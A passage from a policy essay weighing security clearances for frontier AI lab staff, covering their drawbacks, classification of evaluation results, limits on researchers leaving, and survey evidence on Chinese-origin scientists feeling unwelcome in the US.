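Others have since joined him. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat frontier labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. An August 2025 essay in War on the Rocks also called for military-grade security, although its author has written extensively about the harm done by government secrecy. The author's main fear was that China would develop advanced AI first, perhaps by stealing it.

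They are right that a company can't be expected to defeat a major intelligence service alone. But the government can help without requiring clearances, which have four drawbacks of their own:

- They are slow. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that government hiring typically takes months, while in an AI crisis days would matter.
- They create a file that a spy would love to have. Applicants disclose their foreign contacts and personal weaknesses, which is nearly everything a blackmailer needs, as a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* points out. Chinese state hackers stole 22 million such records from the US government.
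- They give officials power over people's careers. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, American courts have generally refused to second-guess the denial of a clearance. An official who disliked a lab's politics could take away its chief scientist's access, and a judge would probably not examine the reasons.
- They favour big companies. RAND, which studied security rules in seven American industries, warns that overly strict requirements could shut out small firms and limit innovation.

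Clearances also don't reliably stop spies, since Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes both had them. Aschenbrenner himself estimated that only dozens of people at a lab needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. If so, the government might do better to clear only those people, though it would have to find a way to include the foreigners among them.

His proposal to limit people's freedom to leave is the hardest to accept, because it resembles what China now does to its researchers. The Australian Institute of International Affairs considers such controls unthinkable in Western countries. For people whose training was publicly funded, it suggests milder conditions, such as a cooling-off period before joining a competitor or a duty to report later jobs. California law voids most noncompete agreements, so labs there couldn't impose a cooling-off period unless the law changed.

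### What cleared staff could no longer say

A person who receives a clearance signs a lifelong promise to share classified information only with people who have a clearance and a need to know it. People with access to intelligence secrets must also submit any writing that touches on those secrets for review before publishing it. Penalties can include the loss of earnings as well as prison. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had skipped the review, although the government didn't claim that the book contained any secrets.

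A clearance doesn't by itself make a lab's research secret. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. An engineer with a clearance could still discuss work that her company funded and kept under its own control, subject to her employment contract. But the more the government directs and funds frontier research, as Aschenbrenner wants, the more of it officials could classify. Constantin notes that officials have seldom used clearances to restrict theoretical science, so the NSA's proposals for cryptographers would be a considerable change.

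An outside evaluator might ask a lab whether its new model can break into power stations. Today an employee with the company's permission can describe the test and its result. If the US government had commissioned the test and classified the result, the employee could tell only evaluators with clearances, and a British evaluator would also need an agreement between the American and British governments. An evaluator who wasn't told might publish a reassuring report without knowing about the most worrying test. The employee could still complain to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but the inspector general and the committees might be unable to tell the public either.

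There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a power station would help criminals do the same. Semafor makes a similar argument about the government's unpublished guidelines for AI models, which may give the government a head start on new hacking methods and defences. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants those guidelines published, partly because the big companies have read them and most open-source developers haven't. Officials could largely address both concerns by classifying the method of attack but disclosing that the model can carry it out. They would have to commit to this before the first embarrassing result, because outsiders can't object if they don't know that a result is being withheld.

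### Scientists who feel unwelcome

The best survey of how suspicion affects scientists comes from universities. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyses answers from 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran the survey between December 2021 and March 2022, around the end of the China Initiative. It asked respondents whether they felt safe, had considered leaving or avoided government grants.

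About 72% of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to conduct research in the United States. About 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

The results probably overstate how many people will leave. Frightened scientists had more reason to answer, and violence against Asian Americans during the pandemic had also frightened many of them. Scientists who consider leaving may not go, and most of the established researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed have stayed. But Xie, Lin and colleagues also tracked scientists' affiliations through their papers, and found that the number of Chinese-origin scientists leaving the United States each year rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021.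 Part of the rise must reflect better jobs in China and growth in the number of Chinese scientists in America.

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used CVs and publications to compare ethnically Chinese students with others as relations between America and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead, so not all of the students America lost went to China. The drop in attendance was much larger than the drop in staying, which suggests that a lab could lose most of the people a ban deters before it has any contact with them.

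Neither study surveyed staff at frontier labs, who earn far more than professors and may put up with more. The clearest case from a lab is Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025. That month Anthropic had tightened its ban on Chinese-owned customers and described China as an adversarial nation. Yao wrote on his blog that Anthropic's anti-Chinese statements accounted for about 40% of his decision, although he thought most of his colleagues disagreed with them. Anthropic had not restricted his work or questioned his loyalty. He could not have moved to Google DeepMind, which is also American-owned, if the government had barred foreigners from every frontier lab.
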